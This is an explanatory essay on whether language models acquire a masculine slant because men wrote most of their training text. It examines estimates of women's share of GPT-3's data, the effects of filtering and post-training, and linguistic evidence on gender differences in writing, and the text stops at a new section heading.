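# Does the Predominance of Men's Writing in Training Data Shape How Language Models Interpret the World?

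## What is the claim, and how could an author's gender reach a model?

A large language model is a computer program that learns to produce text from a very large collection of existing text. Chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini run on these models, and people use them to draft letters, answer questions, summarise documents and, increasingly, judge other people's writing. Men probably wrote most of the text the models learned from. By one rough estimate, women wrote just over a quarter of the text used to train GPT-3, a model OpenAI released in 2020. Some researchers and critics argue that this imbalance gives the models a masculine slant, both in the text they produce and in how they treat the text they receive.

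The claim is that language models have a masculine slant, and that they have it because men wrote most of the training text. People often offer evidence of the slant as if it also established the cause.

### From text to model

Developers build a model in two main stages. In pretraining, the first and by far the largest, the program receives the opening of a passage from a book, a news article, a forum thread or a piece of code, and adjusts millions or billions of internal numbers to give a higher probability to the next token, which is a word or part of a word. Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues (2025), in *Olmo 3*, published the data and code for every stage of a model family, and their pretraining used 5.9 trillion tokens. Pretraining produces a base model, which continues text and does little else.

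Post-training turns the base model into an assistant, called the instruction-tuned model. Developers first train it to imitate example dialogues, then to prefer the better of two answers, and then, often, to earn rewards for good responses. For the larger Olmo 3 model, base training took about 47 days and post-training about nine. People write some of the post-training text, and models generate some of it. Ettinger and colleagues, for example, included synthetic examples in their post-training data.

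A writer's traits can matter to a model even when the training data doesn't identify the writer. Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026) point out in *The Persona Selection Model* that predicting the next post in a forum discussion requires simulating the people in it, with their goals, writing styles and dispositions. If one member is curt and another effusive, a model that picks up the difference predicts better. According to the literature review in *Which Answer Did the Seventeen-Year-Old Write?* (2026), it is now well established that language models can infer attributes of an author from text.

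A little probability theory makes the mechanism exact. Suppose that a passage, the context $c$, breaks off, and that men and women would tend to continue it differently. Leaving aside writers of other genders and texts with several authors, the best possible prediction of the next word $w$ is a weighted average:

$$P(w \mid c) = P(\text{man} \mid c)\,P(w \mid c, \text{man}) + P(\text{woman} \mid c)\,P(w \mid c, \text{woman})$$

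Before the passage gives any clue to its writer, the weights are men's and women's shares of that sort of text. If men wrote three quarters of it, the odds that the writer is a man start at 3 to 1, and the prediction favours men's wording. If the passage is three times as probable from a woman as from a man, the odds fall to even and the prediction no longer favours either gender's wording.

So the imbalance has no effect where men and women would write the same thing, and its effect shrinks as the context reveals more about the writer. The relevant share of men is the share among people who write in that kind of context, not in the whole corpus, since a forum for new mothers and a mailing list for programmers have very different proportions of men and women. A trained model only approximates this ideal, and it may have no internal representation that corresponds to the labels "man" and "woman".

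Developers also choose how much of each source to use. Ettinger and colleagues drew about 6 trillion tokens from a pool of 9 trillion and repeated text they rated as higher in quality. *Repetition Mismatch* (2026) describes the proportions given to each source as having a substantial impact on performance, meaning general ability rather than gendered behaviour. For gender too, the relevant measure is who wrote the selected text, weighted by how often the model was trained on it.

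The claim in *AI-generated stories favour stability over change* (2025) that models "will replicate any bias in the training data" is too strong. *Voice, Bias, and Coreference* (2025) examined speech translation systems, which must often choose a masculine or feminine form for a word. The training corpus leaned clearly masculine for the terms studied, yet none of the systems closely followed the corpus term by term.

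Post-training can also affect how much of what a model represents internally shows in its answers. Hafner (2025), in *Do language models have an issue with gender?*, reports tests on 16 models and argues that developers' fixes hide sexist associations but leave them in the model's internal representations. Laubrock (2026), in *Represented but misread*, found a similar gap when testing whether models could tell German text written by humans from text written by AI. He trained probes, simple classifiers that take a model's internal activity as input, on six base models and their post-trained versions. The probes separated the two kinds of text well, but the models' own answers did not, and post-training made those answers worse on average. When the models judged whether negated statements were true, however, post-training corrected answers that several base models had got wrong.

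Laubrock also added 2,000 correctly labelled news texts to otherwise identical fine-tuning data. Answers improved on newspaper and textbook passages but were reversed on chat messages. If 2,000 examples can change answers this much, a gendered judgement in a finished assistant may have little to do with the trillions of tokens used in pretraining. Comparing the base model with its instruction-tuned version would test this.

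### Writer, subject and addressee

Talk of "male-dominated data" conflates several facts about a text. Dinan, Fan and colleagues (2020), in *Multi-Dimensional Gender Bias Classification*, separated the gender of the person a text is about, the person it addresses and the person who wrote it. They trained classifiers on each kind of label and tested them on sentences that annotators had rewritten to make one of these three genders clear. A classifier trained on writers' gender scored 78% on writers, 57% on addressees and 47% on subjects. The separation is imperfect, since the classifier trained on subjects scored 68% on writers, but measuring one is clearly a poor substitute for measuring another.

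*Author imbalance* means unequal shares of training text written by men and by women. *Mention imbalance* means unequal shares of text about men and about women, whoever wrote it. People easily confuse the two. For example, more than 80% of the Wikipedia examples that Dinan and colleagues used are about men, which is a mention imbalance, but the gender of the people who wrote those examples is unknown. If a man writes a biography of a woman chemist, he reduces the mention imbalance but adds to the author imbalance.

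The addressee also matters, because people adjust their language to whoever they are talking to. An assistant's addressee is the user, and a model that answers women and men differently may have learned to do so from how people of either gender write to women.

### Where the claim comes from

The worry is older than language models. In *Artificial Knowing*, Adam (1998) asked whose knowledge the AI systems of her day contained. Keyes and Creel (2022) retell her two main cases in *Artificial Knowing Otherwise*. Cyc, which Douglas Lenat founded in 1984, was a huge store of common-sense statements that engineers typed in by hand. One was that a driver in late twentieth-century America is unlikely to get a speeding ticket for going less than five miles an hour over the limit. The engineers classed this as "knowledge" rather than "belief". Adam objected that it looked uncontroversial only from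 their own position, because a driver's race, age and gender may affect the odds of a ticket. Soar, Allen Newell's problem-solving program, drew its strategies from studies of human problem solvers, all of them young male students at one American institute. In *Designing Intersections-Designing Subjectivity*, Adam and Chloe Furnival argued that such systems can appear "perspectiveless" while ignoring other people's knowledge.

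Adam's question has its background in feminist standpoint theory, developed by writers such as Dorothy Smith, Nancy Hartsock, Patricia Hill Collins and Sandra Harding. The theory starts from the idea that a person's social position shapes what they come to know. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Feminist Epistemology and Philosophy of Science* gives the example of a woman's demure smile, which a man might take for flirtation and another woman for a polite defence against unwanted attention. The entry uses "androcentric" to describe a picture of the world centred on what men want, feel or value. It also notes that feminist epistemologists do not regard "2+2=4" or "grass is green" as gendered knowledge. If the theory is a guide, a slant should appear in a model's interpretations of smiles and quarrels but not in its arithmetic.

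Standpoint theory gives only limited support to counting authors by gender. Wylie (2003), in *Why Standpoint Matters*, insists that a workable version of the theory must not assume that women share an essence or that oppressed people automatically know better. She distinguishes a social location, which a person simply occupies, from a standpoint, which people achieve by thinking critically about that location. More text by women would add writing from a different location, but it would not by itself supply a feminist standpoint, and much of it might be androcentric.

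Language models changed the problem because they learn from the text of millions of writers who contradict one another, many of them women, rather than from beliefs that someone typed in. Bender, Gebru and colleagues (2021) argued in *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots* that size alone does not make such a collection diverse, because each step in assembling it favours those already dominant. Some people have less access to the internet. Harassment drives some off the large sites, and crawlers are less likely to find the smaller sites where they gather. Filters then remove more text. OpenAI collected the training text for GPT-2, GPT-3's predecessor, by following links posted on Reddit, and a 2016 survey found that 67% of American Reddit users were men. For GPT-3, OpenAI used a classifier to select web pages that resembled that earlier collection, Wikipedia and books. Surveys put women and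 girls at 8.8 to 15% of Wikipedia's contributors.

This is the usual source for the claim about men's writing, though it addresses "hegemonic" viewpoints more broadly and is as concerned with race, age and wealth as with gender. The Reddit figure describes the people who chose the links, but other people wrote most of the linked pages. Bender and colleagues make a good case that the text is skewed. Whether the gender of its writers changes what a model does is a separate, empirical question.

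Kuntz and Silva (2023) put the modern claim most directly in *Who Authors the Internet?* They wrote that men and women differ in style, in what they choose to document and in how they experience the world, and that models "mirror the inputs they are fed". They also estimated women's share of GPT-3's training data at 26.5%, and were open about how much they had to assume.

### What "interpretation" can mean for a program

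The claim can be tested without assuming that a model has an inner viewpoint. *Demographic Biases and Gaps in the Perception of Sexism* (2025) uses "perception" for properties that emerge from training and states that the word does not imply intention or cognition. *A database to support the evaluation of gender biases in GPT-4o output* (2025) treats GPT-4o as a knowing subject with its own standpoint, but only "for methodological reasons".

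Researchers can measure how a model interprets the world in several ways. They can test whether it identifies a writer's emotion as accurately for women as for men. They can have it rate an essay or a comment, or assign blame in a quarrel, and compare its judgements with those of men and women. When a story leaves a character's gender open, a model will often assume one, and researchers can record which. A model's *default perspective* is the group whose judgements it matches best when nobody has told it whose view to take. A *masculine default* is the treatment of a person of unstated gender as male.

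It is hard to establish from a model's internals whether it represents its user. In 2024, researchers trained probes on Llama-2-Chat-13B, a model from Meta, that recovered a user's gender, age, education and social class from a conversation with 94 to 98% accuracy. They took this as evidence that the model represents its user internally. *How High Is 0.6?* (2026) found that simple classifiers reached 91 to 98% using only the users' words, so the cues were already in the text. The model may still represent its user, but the published accuracies can't show that it does.

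The reasons a model gives also need careful interpretation. *A Matter of Perspective(s)* (2025) coded whose viewpoint humans and models took when explaining judgements about subtle sexism. Llama 3.1 took the victim's viewpoint in 95% of its responses, but this does not show that it judges as women do, because men can take a victim's viewpoint too.

### Four routes

An imbalance in authors' gender could affect a model's output through style, choice of topics, associations between words, or judgements. The most direct test of any of these routes is to change the share of training text written by women, hold everything else fixed and compare the resulting models. Most studies instead audit finished models, where each route should produce different results.

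An author's gender could reach a model through style. If men write most of a kind of text, a model that imitates the typical writer will tend to write like a man. Given a prompt that reveals nothing about its writer, a base model should produce text closer to men's writing than to women's in the same genre, and it should predict men's text more accurately. The evidence would count against this route if it showed no difference once genre was equal, or a lean toward men's style only after post-training.

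A model that has seen less of women's style may still be able to produce it. Dinan and colleagues fine-tuned a model on Reddit posts tagged by the writer's apparent gender. It wrote things like "Awwww, that sounds wonderful" when the tag was set to feminine and "You can do it bro!" when it was set to masculine. A classifier had assigned the tags, so these are styles that a program counts as gendered, not styles learned from writers whose gender was known. The claim requires that a model lean toward men's writing when there is no tag.

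When people rate a model's gender, their ratings partly reflect their own expectations. In *A Cracked Mirror*, Fadaei, Moran and Yasseri (2026) had 1,060 American adults chat with models and rate the models' gender from 0 (very masculine) to 6 (very feminine). Models instructed to be neither masculine nor feminine averaged 2.73, slightly on the masculine side, and women rated them as more masculine than men did.

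**Topics.** Even if men and women wrote identically about any given subject, their gender could affect a model if they wrote about different subjects. A model trained mostly on men's writing should then know less about subjects that women document more than men do, and drift towards men's subjects when left to choose. Equal knowledge of both would be evidence against this route. In a similar case involving race, *AI-generated stories favour stability over change* cites evidence that GPT-4 knows popular novels by White American authors better than novels by Black American authors. Such a gap shows that some text was scarce or seldom repeated in the training data, but not whose writing was missing.

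A model learns associations between words, including which words tend to appear near "woman". Hafner lists some of the sources, from feminist blogs and health websites to men's-rights threads on Reddit, and explains that a model can learn from all of them together that a sentence beginning "women are" is likely to continue with a stereotype. Dinan and colleagues measured such associations by dividing a word's frequency in biographies of people of one gender by its overall frequency, $P(\text{word} \mid \text{gender})/P(\text{word})$. On Wikipedia, "presiding", "oversee" and "finance" stood out for men, and "kisses", "cooking" and "danced" for women.

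Those ratios describe who is written about, and women can write stereotyped biographies too. The imbalance in authorship matters here only if men and women describe the same kinds of people differently. If they do, a model trained on men's descriptions of women should form different associations from one trained on women's descriptions of women in similar roles. If the associations are the same, the better explanation is the imbalance in who is mentioned, or a stereotype that both genders share.

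**Judgements** are the route that comes closest to "interpreting the world". Bender and colleagues cite research in which men and women assessed online sexual harassment significantly differently, so any automatic definition of it will agree with some people and disagree with others. If men's assessments dominate the training text, a model that isn't told whose view to take should give ratings closer to men's average where men and women disagree, and show no lean where they agree. Ratings closer to women's average, or equally close to both, would count against the claim. It would also count against the claim if an instruction-tuned model leaned towards men's ratings but its base model did not, because the raters and examples used in post-training would then be the more likely cause.

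## How much of the training text did women write?

No one has an exact count, because most web pages don't reliably record their author's gender and the largest developers don't publish their training text. The estimate that women wrote 26.5% of GPT-3's training text comes from Kuntz and Silva, then at the University of Pittsburgh. For each source on OpenAI's short list of what went into GPT-3, they looked for a known statistic that could serve as a proxy for the share women wrote.

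### How Kuntz and Silva reached 26.5%

| Source | Weight in training | Women's share | What the share counts | Contribution to total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Common Crawl, a copy of much of the public web | 60% | 19% | Average for patent owners, Wikipedia editors and news reporters | 11.4 points |
| WebText2, pages that popular Reddit posts linked to | 22% | 31% | Reddit users in 2016 | 6.8 points |
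| Books1 and Books2 | 16% | 50% | Recently published books | 8.0 points |
| English Wikipedia | 3% | 9% | Wikipedia editors around 2010 | 0.3 points |

The total is a weighted average:

$$0.60 \times 19 + 0.22 \times 31 + 0.16 \times 50 + 0.03 \times 9 \approx 26.5$$

The weights add up to 101% because of rounding. They are the right weights to use here because they reflect how often OpenAI drew on each source during training, rather than the source's size. The shares are much less reliable.

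The 19% for Common Crawl matters most because it applies to well over half of the text. OpenAI has not released its filtered version of Common Crawl, so Kuntz and Silva used C4, a different filtered version whose contents other researchers had documented. The largest site in C4 was Google's patent database, followed by Wikipedia. Ten of the 25 largest sites were news outlets, such as the New York Times and Forbes. Women were 13% of American patent owners, 9% of Wikipedia editors and 36% of reporters, which average about 19%.

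That average weights patents and Wikipedia equally, although C4 contained about five times as much patent text as Wikipedia text. Weighting those two by size gives about 12%. But patent attorneys often draft the applications, and women were 22% of the attorneys and agents registered with the American patent office. Using 22% for patents would raise the three-way average to about 22%.

These adjustments matter less than the fact that the 25 largest sites together supplied only about 1% of C4. Kuntz and Silva acknowledge this and treat the 1% as representative because they had little information about the rest. They add that blogs would probably raise women's share, and that company websites and papers with several authors are hard to assign to either gender.

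It is easy to work out how much this assumption matters. If $x$ is the percentage of Common Crawl text that women wrote, and the other three proxies are correct, then

$$\text{women's share of the total} = 15.1 + 0.6x$$

If women wrote 19% of the Common Crawl text, they wrote 26.5% of the total. If they wrote 40% of it, their share of the total rises to about 39%, and at 50% it rises to about 45%. Their share of the total would pass one half only if they wrote more than 58% of the Common Crawl text. The estimate therefore gives reasonable support to the claim that men wrote most of GPT-3's training text, but very little to the claim that women wrote about a quarter of it.

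For WebText2, OpenAI took the pages linked from Reddit posts with at least three upvotes, so the 31% refers to the people who chose the pages, not those who wrote them. Kuntz and Silva recognise this, and argue that a mostly male group of users would still favour pages that interest men. They may well be right about the topics of the pages, but it doesn't follow that women wrote 31% of them.

The 50% figure for books comes from the economist Joel Waldfogel's research on titles in the Library of Congress. Women wrote 18% of the books published in 1960 and about half of those published recently. OpenAI has not said which books it used. Researchers suspect that Books1 was a collection of about 11,000 free, self-published books, and women are over-represented in self-publishing. Some suspect that Books2 came from pirate libraries, which could hold many older books. If women wrote only 30% of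 the two collections, the overall estimate of women's share would fall to about 23%.

Women's share of titles can also differ from their share of words. Among the free books on Smashwords, the site that supplied the collection suspected to be Books1, a tenth of the authors wrote 59% of the words, so a few prolific writers of either gender could move women's share of the text far from 50%. Similarly, the number of women who edit Wikipedia is a poor guide to how much of its text they wrote.

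### What newer figures change

Some of the proxies were already old when Kuntz and Silva published in 2023. The Wikipedia figure and the survey of 522 media companies behind the news figure both date from about 2010. Old figures can still suit GPT-3, because it learned from old text. The 2016 figure for Reddit, for example, is close in time to the links that OpenAI collected. Newer figures are a better guide for models trained more recently.

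The share of women among Wikipedia's editors has changed only a little. Wiki Education's *Wikipedia is missing people and perspectives* (2025) reports that in the Wikimedia Foundation's latest survey of editors, 14% identified as women, 5% as gender diverse and 80% as men, with more than one answer allowed. In the United States, 16 to 18% were women. The Signpost (2024), a newspaper that Wikipedia's volunteers produce, reported more balanced figures from another survey, but that survey was not limited to contributors, who write the text that models are trained on.

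Because Wikipedia has a weight of only 3%, raising women's share of it from 9% to 14% adds less than a fifth of a percentage point to the total. The scarcity of women among Wikipedia's editors is good evidence about Wikipedia, which is a small part of the training data, but critics often cite it as evidence about training data in general.

The share of women has changed more on Reddit. Pew Research Center's *Who uses YouTube, WhatsApp and Reddit* reports that 23% of American men and 12% of American women used the site in 2021, which makes women about a third of its American users. *Americans' Social Media Use 2025* (Gottfried and Park, 2025), a Pew survey of 5,022 adults, found that men were still more likely to use Reddit, but the gap appears to have narrowed. The trade magazine JCK reports the survey's figures as 29% of men and 23% of women, which would make women about 44% of users. *Reddit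 COO targets 1 billion users* (Birchall, 2026) reports that women are more than half of Reddit's users in Britain.

The proportion of men among people who get news on Reddit has changed less, and this group may be a better guide to who shares and votes on links. In 2016, 71% of them were men, according to Pew Research Center's *Seven-in-Ten Reddit Users Get News on the Site*. A decade later, 12% of American men and 6% of women regularly got news there, according to Pew's *Social Media and News Fact Sheet* (2026), so men are still about two thirds of the group.

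Reddit's users have also become more important as authors. GPT-3's listed sources include pages that Reddit linked to (WebText2) but not Reddit's own discussions. In 2024, Reddit licensed its archive of conversations to Google and OpenAI, as Birchall reports. Users wrote that text, so their gender is a better proxy for the writers' gender than it was for WebText2. It is still imperfect, because many users read without posting and the archive includes years in which men were a larger majority.

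Women have come closer to parity in news. The Global Media Monitoring Project's *GMMP 2025 Key Findings* (2025) put women at 41% of reporters in print and broadcast news, up from 28% in 1995. On news websites, their share rose from 25% in 2015 to 42% in 2020, but only to 43% in 2025. The 2025 figures come from a single day, May 6, but they cover 30,049 articles in 94 countries, according to the project's *Who Makes the News?* (2025). Women were slightly more than half of online reporters in North America, and their share was lowest in Africa.

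Women's share of news writing also varies widely by subject. Kuntz and Silva cite a 2023 Pew survey in which women were 46% of American journalists, but 15% of those who covered sport and 64% of those who covered health. A model could therefore learn about football mostly from men and about medicine mostly from women, even if its news text as a whole were balanced.

In the news survey, women were 29% of the people in stories by women and 24% of the people in stories by men. If women wrote every story and the 29% held, men would still be about seven in ten of the people in the news. The shortage of women reporters therefore explains only a small part of the shortage of women in these stories. Even the five-point gap may partly reflect the subjects that editors assign to women.

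GPT-3's list of sources has no separate entries for scientific papers or computer code, but developers now use a great deal of both. Women were 41% of active researchers worldwide in 2022, according to the publisher Elsevier's *Progress Toward Gender Equality in Research & Innovation* (2024). They were about 5% of respondents to Stack Overflow's 2022 survey of software developers, though the respondents are not a random sample of programmers. A model probably learns less about how men see the world from code than from prose, so any influence is more likely to come from the comments and discussions around the code.

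The newer figures can go into the same formula. Women's share of Common Crawl becomes the average of 13% for patents, 14% for Wikipedia and 43% for online news, or about 23%:

$$0.60 \times 23 + 0.22 \times 44 + 0.16 \times 50 + 0.03 \times 14 \approx 32$$

Counting Reddit's news readers instead of its users raises the estimate to a little under 30%. The increase is real, but neither figure is much more reliable than 26.5%, because both are still based on the same 1% of C4.

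### Would disclosure settle the question?

Kuntz and Silva expected readers to object to their method, and they reply that having to guess supports their main argument, that developers should disclose what they train on. They had to guess because OpenAI had said so little about its training data. OpenAI said even less about GPT-4's, giving competition and safety as its reasons. They also cite a Stanford assessment that scored developers from 0 to 4 on how well they described their data sources. The average was 2, and GPT-4 scored 1. In a shorter article, Kuntz and Silva add that secrecy prevents outsiders from measuring how much misogynist or pornographic text passed through the developers' filters.

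This is a good argument for disclosure, but disclosure alone would not produce an accurate estimate. Ettinger and colleagues have published the training data for Olmo 3. It is about 76% web pages, 14% academic documents and 7% code, with mathematical web pages making up most of the rest. Wikipedia is well below 1%. If women wrote 41% of the academic documents and 5% of the code, those two sources contribute about 6 percentage points to women's share of the whole. The rest of their share depends on who wrote the web pages. If women wrote 20% of them, the total is about 21%, and if women wrote half, it is about 44%.

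With open data, researchers could draw a random sample of those pages and look for bylines, names and author biographies. That would give a much better estimate than averaging the figures for patents and newspapers. Many pages would still have no named author, or would have several. A program could guess the gender of anonymous writers from their style, but using its guesses to test whether men and women write differently would be circular, because the guesses would be based on such differences.

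### Do filters remove more of women's writing?

Developers discard most of the web text they collect, so women's share of the training text may differ from their share of the web. *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (Brown et al., 2020), the original paper on GPT-3, reports that filtering reduced the Common Crawl text from 45 terabytes to 570 gigabytes, a little over 1% of the original. Kuntz and Silva give the unfiltered figure as the amount of text that GPT-3 trained on.

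A filter can be very strict without affecting the balance, as long as it is equally strict with everyone. Suppose that women wrote a share $s$ of the original text, and that the filter keeps a fraction $k_w$ of women's text and $k_m$ of men's. Women's share afterwards is

$$s' = \frac{s\,k_w}{s\,k_w + (1-s)\,k_m}$$

If women wrote 40% of the original text, and the filter keeps 2% of their text and 3% of men's, women's share falls to about 31%. If the rates are reversed, women's share rises to 50%.

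There is evidence that filters favour some groups of writers. In *Whose Language Counts as High Quality?*, Gururangan and colleagues (2022) rebuilt the kind of quality filter that OpenAI had used for GPT-3 and applied it to articles from American high-school newspapers. As Kuntz and Silva recount, the filter favoured text from wealthy, urban and educated backgrounds. It also gave high scores to many factually unreliable news articles, so "quality" here means resemblance to certain kinds of text, not accuracy. Gururangan and colleagues compared schools and the areas around them, but did not compare girls' articles with boys'.

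*AboutMe* (2024) covers a much wider range of writers, drawing on the "about" pages of 10.3 million websites, where people and organisations describe themselves. It tests how ten filters treat sites grouped by topic, the creator's social role and location, and finds that some quality filters act in practice as topic filters. One topic is labelled "fashion, women", but this describes a site's subject and perhaps its customers, and a man may well have written the site.

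A filter that selects by topic would change the share of text written by women wherever men and women write about different things. The direction is hard to guess, because the share might fall if the filter selects text that resembles an encyclopedia and rise if it selects text that resembles recent novels.

Lists of banned words could have a similar effect. The makers of C4 deleted every page that contained a word on a list of obscenities, whatever the context. Kuntz and Silva note that researchers who examined the result found that this removed a disproportionate amount of text by minority authors. The researchers used dialect as a proxy for ethnicity and did not estimate the effect on women's writing, which would depend on who writes about sex, bodies and abuse online and which words they use.

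### Who supplies the text and ratings in post-training?

Post-training uses far less text than pretraining, but a small number of examples can change a model's answers considerably, as Laubrock's experiment with 2,000 news texts showed. The people who write and rate post-training examples therefore have a disproportionate influence on the model.

The best-known figures come from *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang et al., 2022), which describes InstructGPT, the model whose training method OpenAI later adapted for ChatGPT. OpenAI hired about 40 contractors, called labellers, to write example answers and rank the answers that models produced. Of the 19 who completed a voluntary survey, half identified as male, 44% as female and 6% as nonbinary or another gender.

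So the group was much closer to gender balance than the pretraining text, by any plausible estimate. If GPT-3 had a masculine slant, a team like this might have weakened it. But OpenAI's researchers wrote the labellers' instructions, and the company selected labellers partly for how well their ratings agreed with the researchers' own. Even a balanced team's ratings may therefore reflect the researchers' views. The survey also covers fewer than half of the labellers for one model, and it is more than four years old.

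Users are another source of training text. OpenAI can train on conversations from personal ChatGPT accounts unless the user opts out, and users can mark answers as good or bad. *How People Use ChatGPT* (Chatterji et al., 2025) estimates users' gender from their first names. In the first few months after ChatGPT's release in late 2022, about 80% of active users had typically masculine names. By June 2025, 48% did, and users with typically feminine names had become a slight majority.

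The method leaves out people whose names do not indicate a gender, and it counts users rather than words. Even so, the shift is large enough that conversations from 2023 and 2025 would come from very different groups. If a developer trains on users' messages or ratings, any resulting lean towards men should be weaker in newer models. OpenAI has not disclosed how much it uses such conversations, or for what.

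A growing part of the training text has no human author. Abdin and colleagues (2024) report in the *Phi-4 Technical Report* that 40% of the pretraining mix for Phi-4, a small Microsoft model, was synthetic, meaning that other models had generated it. Another 15% was web pages that a model had rewritten. The proportion can be higher in post-training. NVIDIA reported in its *Nemotron-4 340B Technical Report* (2024) that over 98% of the data it used at that stage was synthetic. Some synthetic text also enters by accident. Birchall mentions the risk of AI-generated posts spreading on Reddit, whose archive is valuable to developers because people wrote it.

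Synthetic text makes the share that women wrote harder to define. A model that generates training text learned from human writers, so it could pass on an imbalance in its own data. Its text could equally reflect habits it acquired in post-training or what its developers asked for in their prompts. Rewritten pages are even harder to classify. When a model rewords an article by a woman, her choice of subject and her opinions may remain while her style is lost. Such a page should count as a woman's writing in a study of topics or judgements, but not in a study of style.

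## Do men and women write differently enough for a model to learn it?

An imbalance between male and female authors can affect a model's style only if men and women write differently. Linguists had found such differences in speech and letters, but some expected them to vanish in formal writing for an unseen audience. *Gender, Genre, and Writing Style in Formal Written Texts* (Argamon, Koppel and colleagues, 2003) tested this on 604 books and articles from the British National Corpus, a large collection of modern British English. The documents averaged 42,000 words, with equal numbers by men and women in fiction and in each of eight areas of non-fiction.

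Women used more pronouns in both fiction and non-fiction. Men used more determiners, such as "the", "a" and "that", and more nouns specified with "of", as in "garden of roses". The table gives average frequencies per 10,000 words.

| Feature | Fiction, women | Fiction, men | Non-fiction, women | Non-fiction, men |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All pronouns | 977 | 860 | 390 | 282 |
| "You" and its forms | 161 | 119 | 64 | 30 |
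| "She" and its forms | 334 | 154 | 54 | 19 |
| "He" and its forms | 271 | 305 | 91 | 96 |
| Determiners | 908 | 1,041 | 1,152 | 1,247 |
| Nouns followed by "of" | 134 | 148 | 278 | 327 |

Men and women referred to people and things about equally often, with nouns and pronouns together making up 26 to 27% of the words in all four groups, but they did so in different ways. A writer who uses a pronoun assumes that the reader already knows who or what is meant, while a determiner or an "of" phrase helps to specify it. Linguists use the term *involved* for writing with many pronouns and references to people, and *informational* for writing with many nouns and specifiers. Argamon and colleagues use these terms only as labels for features that tend to occur together, and they avoid strong claims about why men and women differ.

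Two articles from the same linguistics journal show the contrast. The woman's begins "My aim in this article" and the man's begins "The main aim of this article". Argamon and colleagues chose the pair to illustrate the pattern, so it isn't evidence of how common the pattern is.

### How large are the differences?

A common measure of size is $d$, the difference between two averages divided by the typical spread within each group:

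$$d = \frac{\text{women's average} - \text{men's average}}{\text{standard deviation within each gender}}$$

The standard errors reported by Argamon and colleagues imply a $d$ of about 0.5 in non-fiction and 0.6 in fiction for pronouns, which women use more. For determiners, which men use more, $d$ is about 0.7 in non-fiction and 1.0 in fiction. These differences are moderate to large, but men's and women's writing still overlaps a lot. If pronoun rates followed a bell curve, a $d$ of 0.5 would mean that a random woman's document had a higher pronoun rate than a random man's 64% of the time.

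The differences are smaller across a wider range of writing. Psychologists who pooled over 14,000 text samples from 70 studies found gender differences in 35 categories of words, but for most of them $d$ was 0.2 or less. At 0.2, the same comparison would come out as expected about 56% of the time. Women used more words about psychological and social processes, and men referred more to impersonal topics and the properties of objects. The differences were larger when people were freer to write as they liked. The British books probably show larger differences partly because word frequencies vary less by chance in a whole book than in a page.

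A program can combine many small differences in writing to predict an author's gender. Koppel, Argamon and Shimoni (2002), in *Automatically Categorizing Written Texts by Author Gender*, used simple features of vocabulary and grammar to identify the author's gender in about 80% of formal documents not used in training. The same technique distinguished fiction from non-fiction about 98% of the time.

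So there are differences for a model to learn, and a language model trained on billions of words could pick up much subtler patterns than these. But an imbalance in authorship can't shift a model's style by more than the difference between men's and women's writing. Suppose a model reproduced the average pronoun rate of its training text, and that text resembled the British non-fiction. If men wrote three quarters of it, the rate would be $0.75 \times 282 + 0.25 \times 390 = 309$ per 10,000 words. If men and women wrote equal amounts, it would be 336. The imbalance would therefore lower the model's pronoun rate by about 8%, or by only about 3% if the text resembled the fiction, and few readers would notice either change.

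### How much of the difference is genre?

Even that calculation assumes that gender itself causes the difference. Argamon and colleagues noticed that men mostly favoured features typical of non-fiction, and women features typical of fiction. Among the 100 most frequent grammatical patterns, those that men used more than women tended to be more common in non-fiction than in fiction (a correlation of 0.76). The gap between genres was also much larger than the gap between women and men. For pronouns it was about five times as wide, with more than 900 per 10,000 words in fiction and 336 in non-fiction.

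Genre is therefore an obvious confound, meaning a third factor that differs along with the author's gender and could produce the effect credited to it. An invented example shows how. Suppose that pronouns make up 2% of the words in technical texts and 10% in personal texts, whoever writes them. Suppose also that 70% of what men write is technical, against 30% of what women write. The overall pronoun rates are then

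$$\text{men: } 0.7 \times 2\% + 0.3 \times 10\% = 4.4\%$$

$$\text{women: } 0.3 \times 2\% + 0.7 \times 10\% = 7.6\%$$

In this example, men and women write exactly alike within each genre, but anyone who ignored genre would conclude that women use over 70% more pronouns than men.

The gender of these imaginary writers would affect a model trained on their text only through their choice of topics and genres, not through a masculine way of writing. If men wrote three quarters of the text, 60% of it would be technical and 5.2% of the words would be pronouns. If men and women wrote equal shares, half would be technical and 6% of the words would be pronouns. The model's writing would reflect that difference when no topic or genre was specified, but in a personal letter, 10% of its words would be pronouns in either case. A developer could remove the effect of the writers' gender altogether by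 fixing the proportions of technical and personal text.

Herring and Paolillo (2006), in *Gender and genre variation in weblogs*, examined 127 entries from 44 blogs. They separated diary entries, about the writer's own life, from "filter" entries, which comment on outside events. Men and women wrote similar numbers of each. They then counted many of the features that Argamon and colleagues had linked to gender. Diary entries had more of the "female" features and filter entries more of the "male" ones, but the writer's gender had no significant overall effect on either set. In one man's diary entry, "female" features made up 9% of the words and "male" features 6%. In a woman's entry about the Iraq war, "male" features made up 10% and "female" features 3%.

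A few individual features differed by gender, but in the unexpected direction about as often as in the expected one. For example, men used more numbers than women, as predicted, but they also used "you" more, which was unexpected.

Herring and Paolillo also tested the Gender Genie, a website that guessed a writer's gender with an algorithm from Koppel and colleagues' research. It was right for 45.5% of 66 blog entries, slightly worse than tossing a coin. When they treated its answers as guesses about genre, counting "female" as diary and "male" as filter, it was right 61% of the time.

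Their article includes other evidence for the same conclusion. In an experiment by Janssen and Murachver, undergraduates wrote passages about either emotional and social matters or political debates, and the topic affected their use of gendered features more than anything else did. Herring had earlier found that members of academic mailing lists tended to adopt the style of the list's majority gender, regardless of their own.

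But 127 entries is too small a sample to show convincingly that there is no difference. A simple comparison of averages between groups of this size would detect a $d$ of 0.5 about four times in five, but a $d$ of 0.2 only about one time in five. The blog study is therefore reasonable evidence against differences as large as those in the British books, but weak evidence against the smaller ones that the psychologists found.

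Herring and Paolillo suggest that dividing the books into finer genres might have made the differences between men's and women's writing disappear there too. Argamon and colleagues had already balanced men and women across eight areas of non-fiction, and the differences remained. But an area such as "arts" or "social science" covers many kinds of writing, so a finer division might still remove the differences. Genre probably explains a large part of the gap, but not necessarily all of it.

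Developers train models on web text without balancing men and women within each genre. Herring and Paolillo had to look beyond their random sample of blogs to find enough filter entries by women, because men wrote most of the filter blogs. So in ordinary web text, men's and women's blogs will often differ in language because they differ in genre, even if gender has no effect of its own.

### Do readers agree on what sounds masculine?

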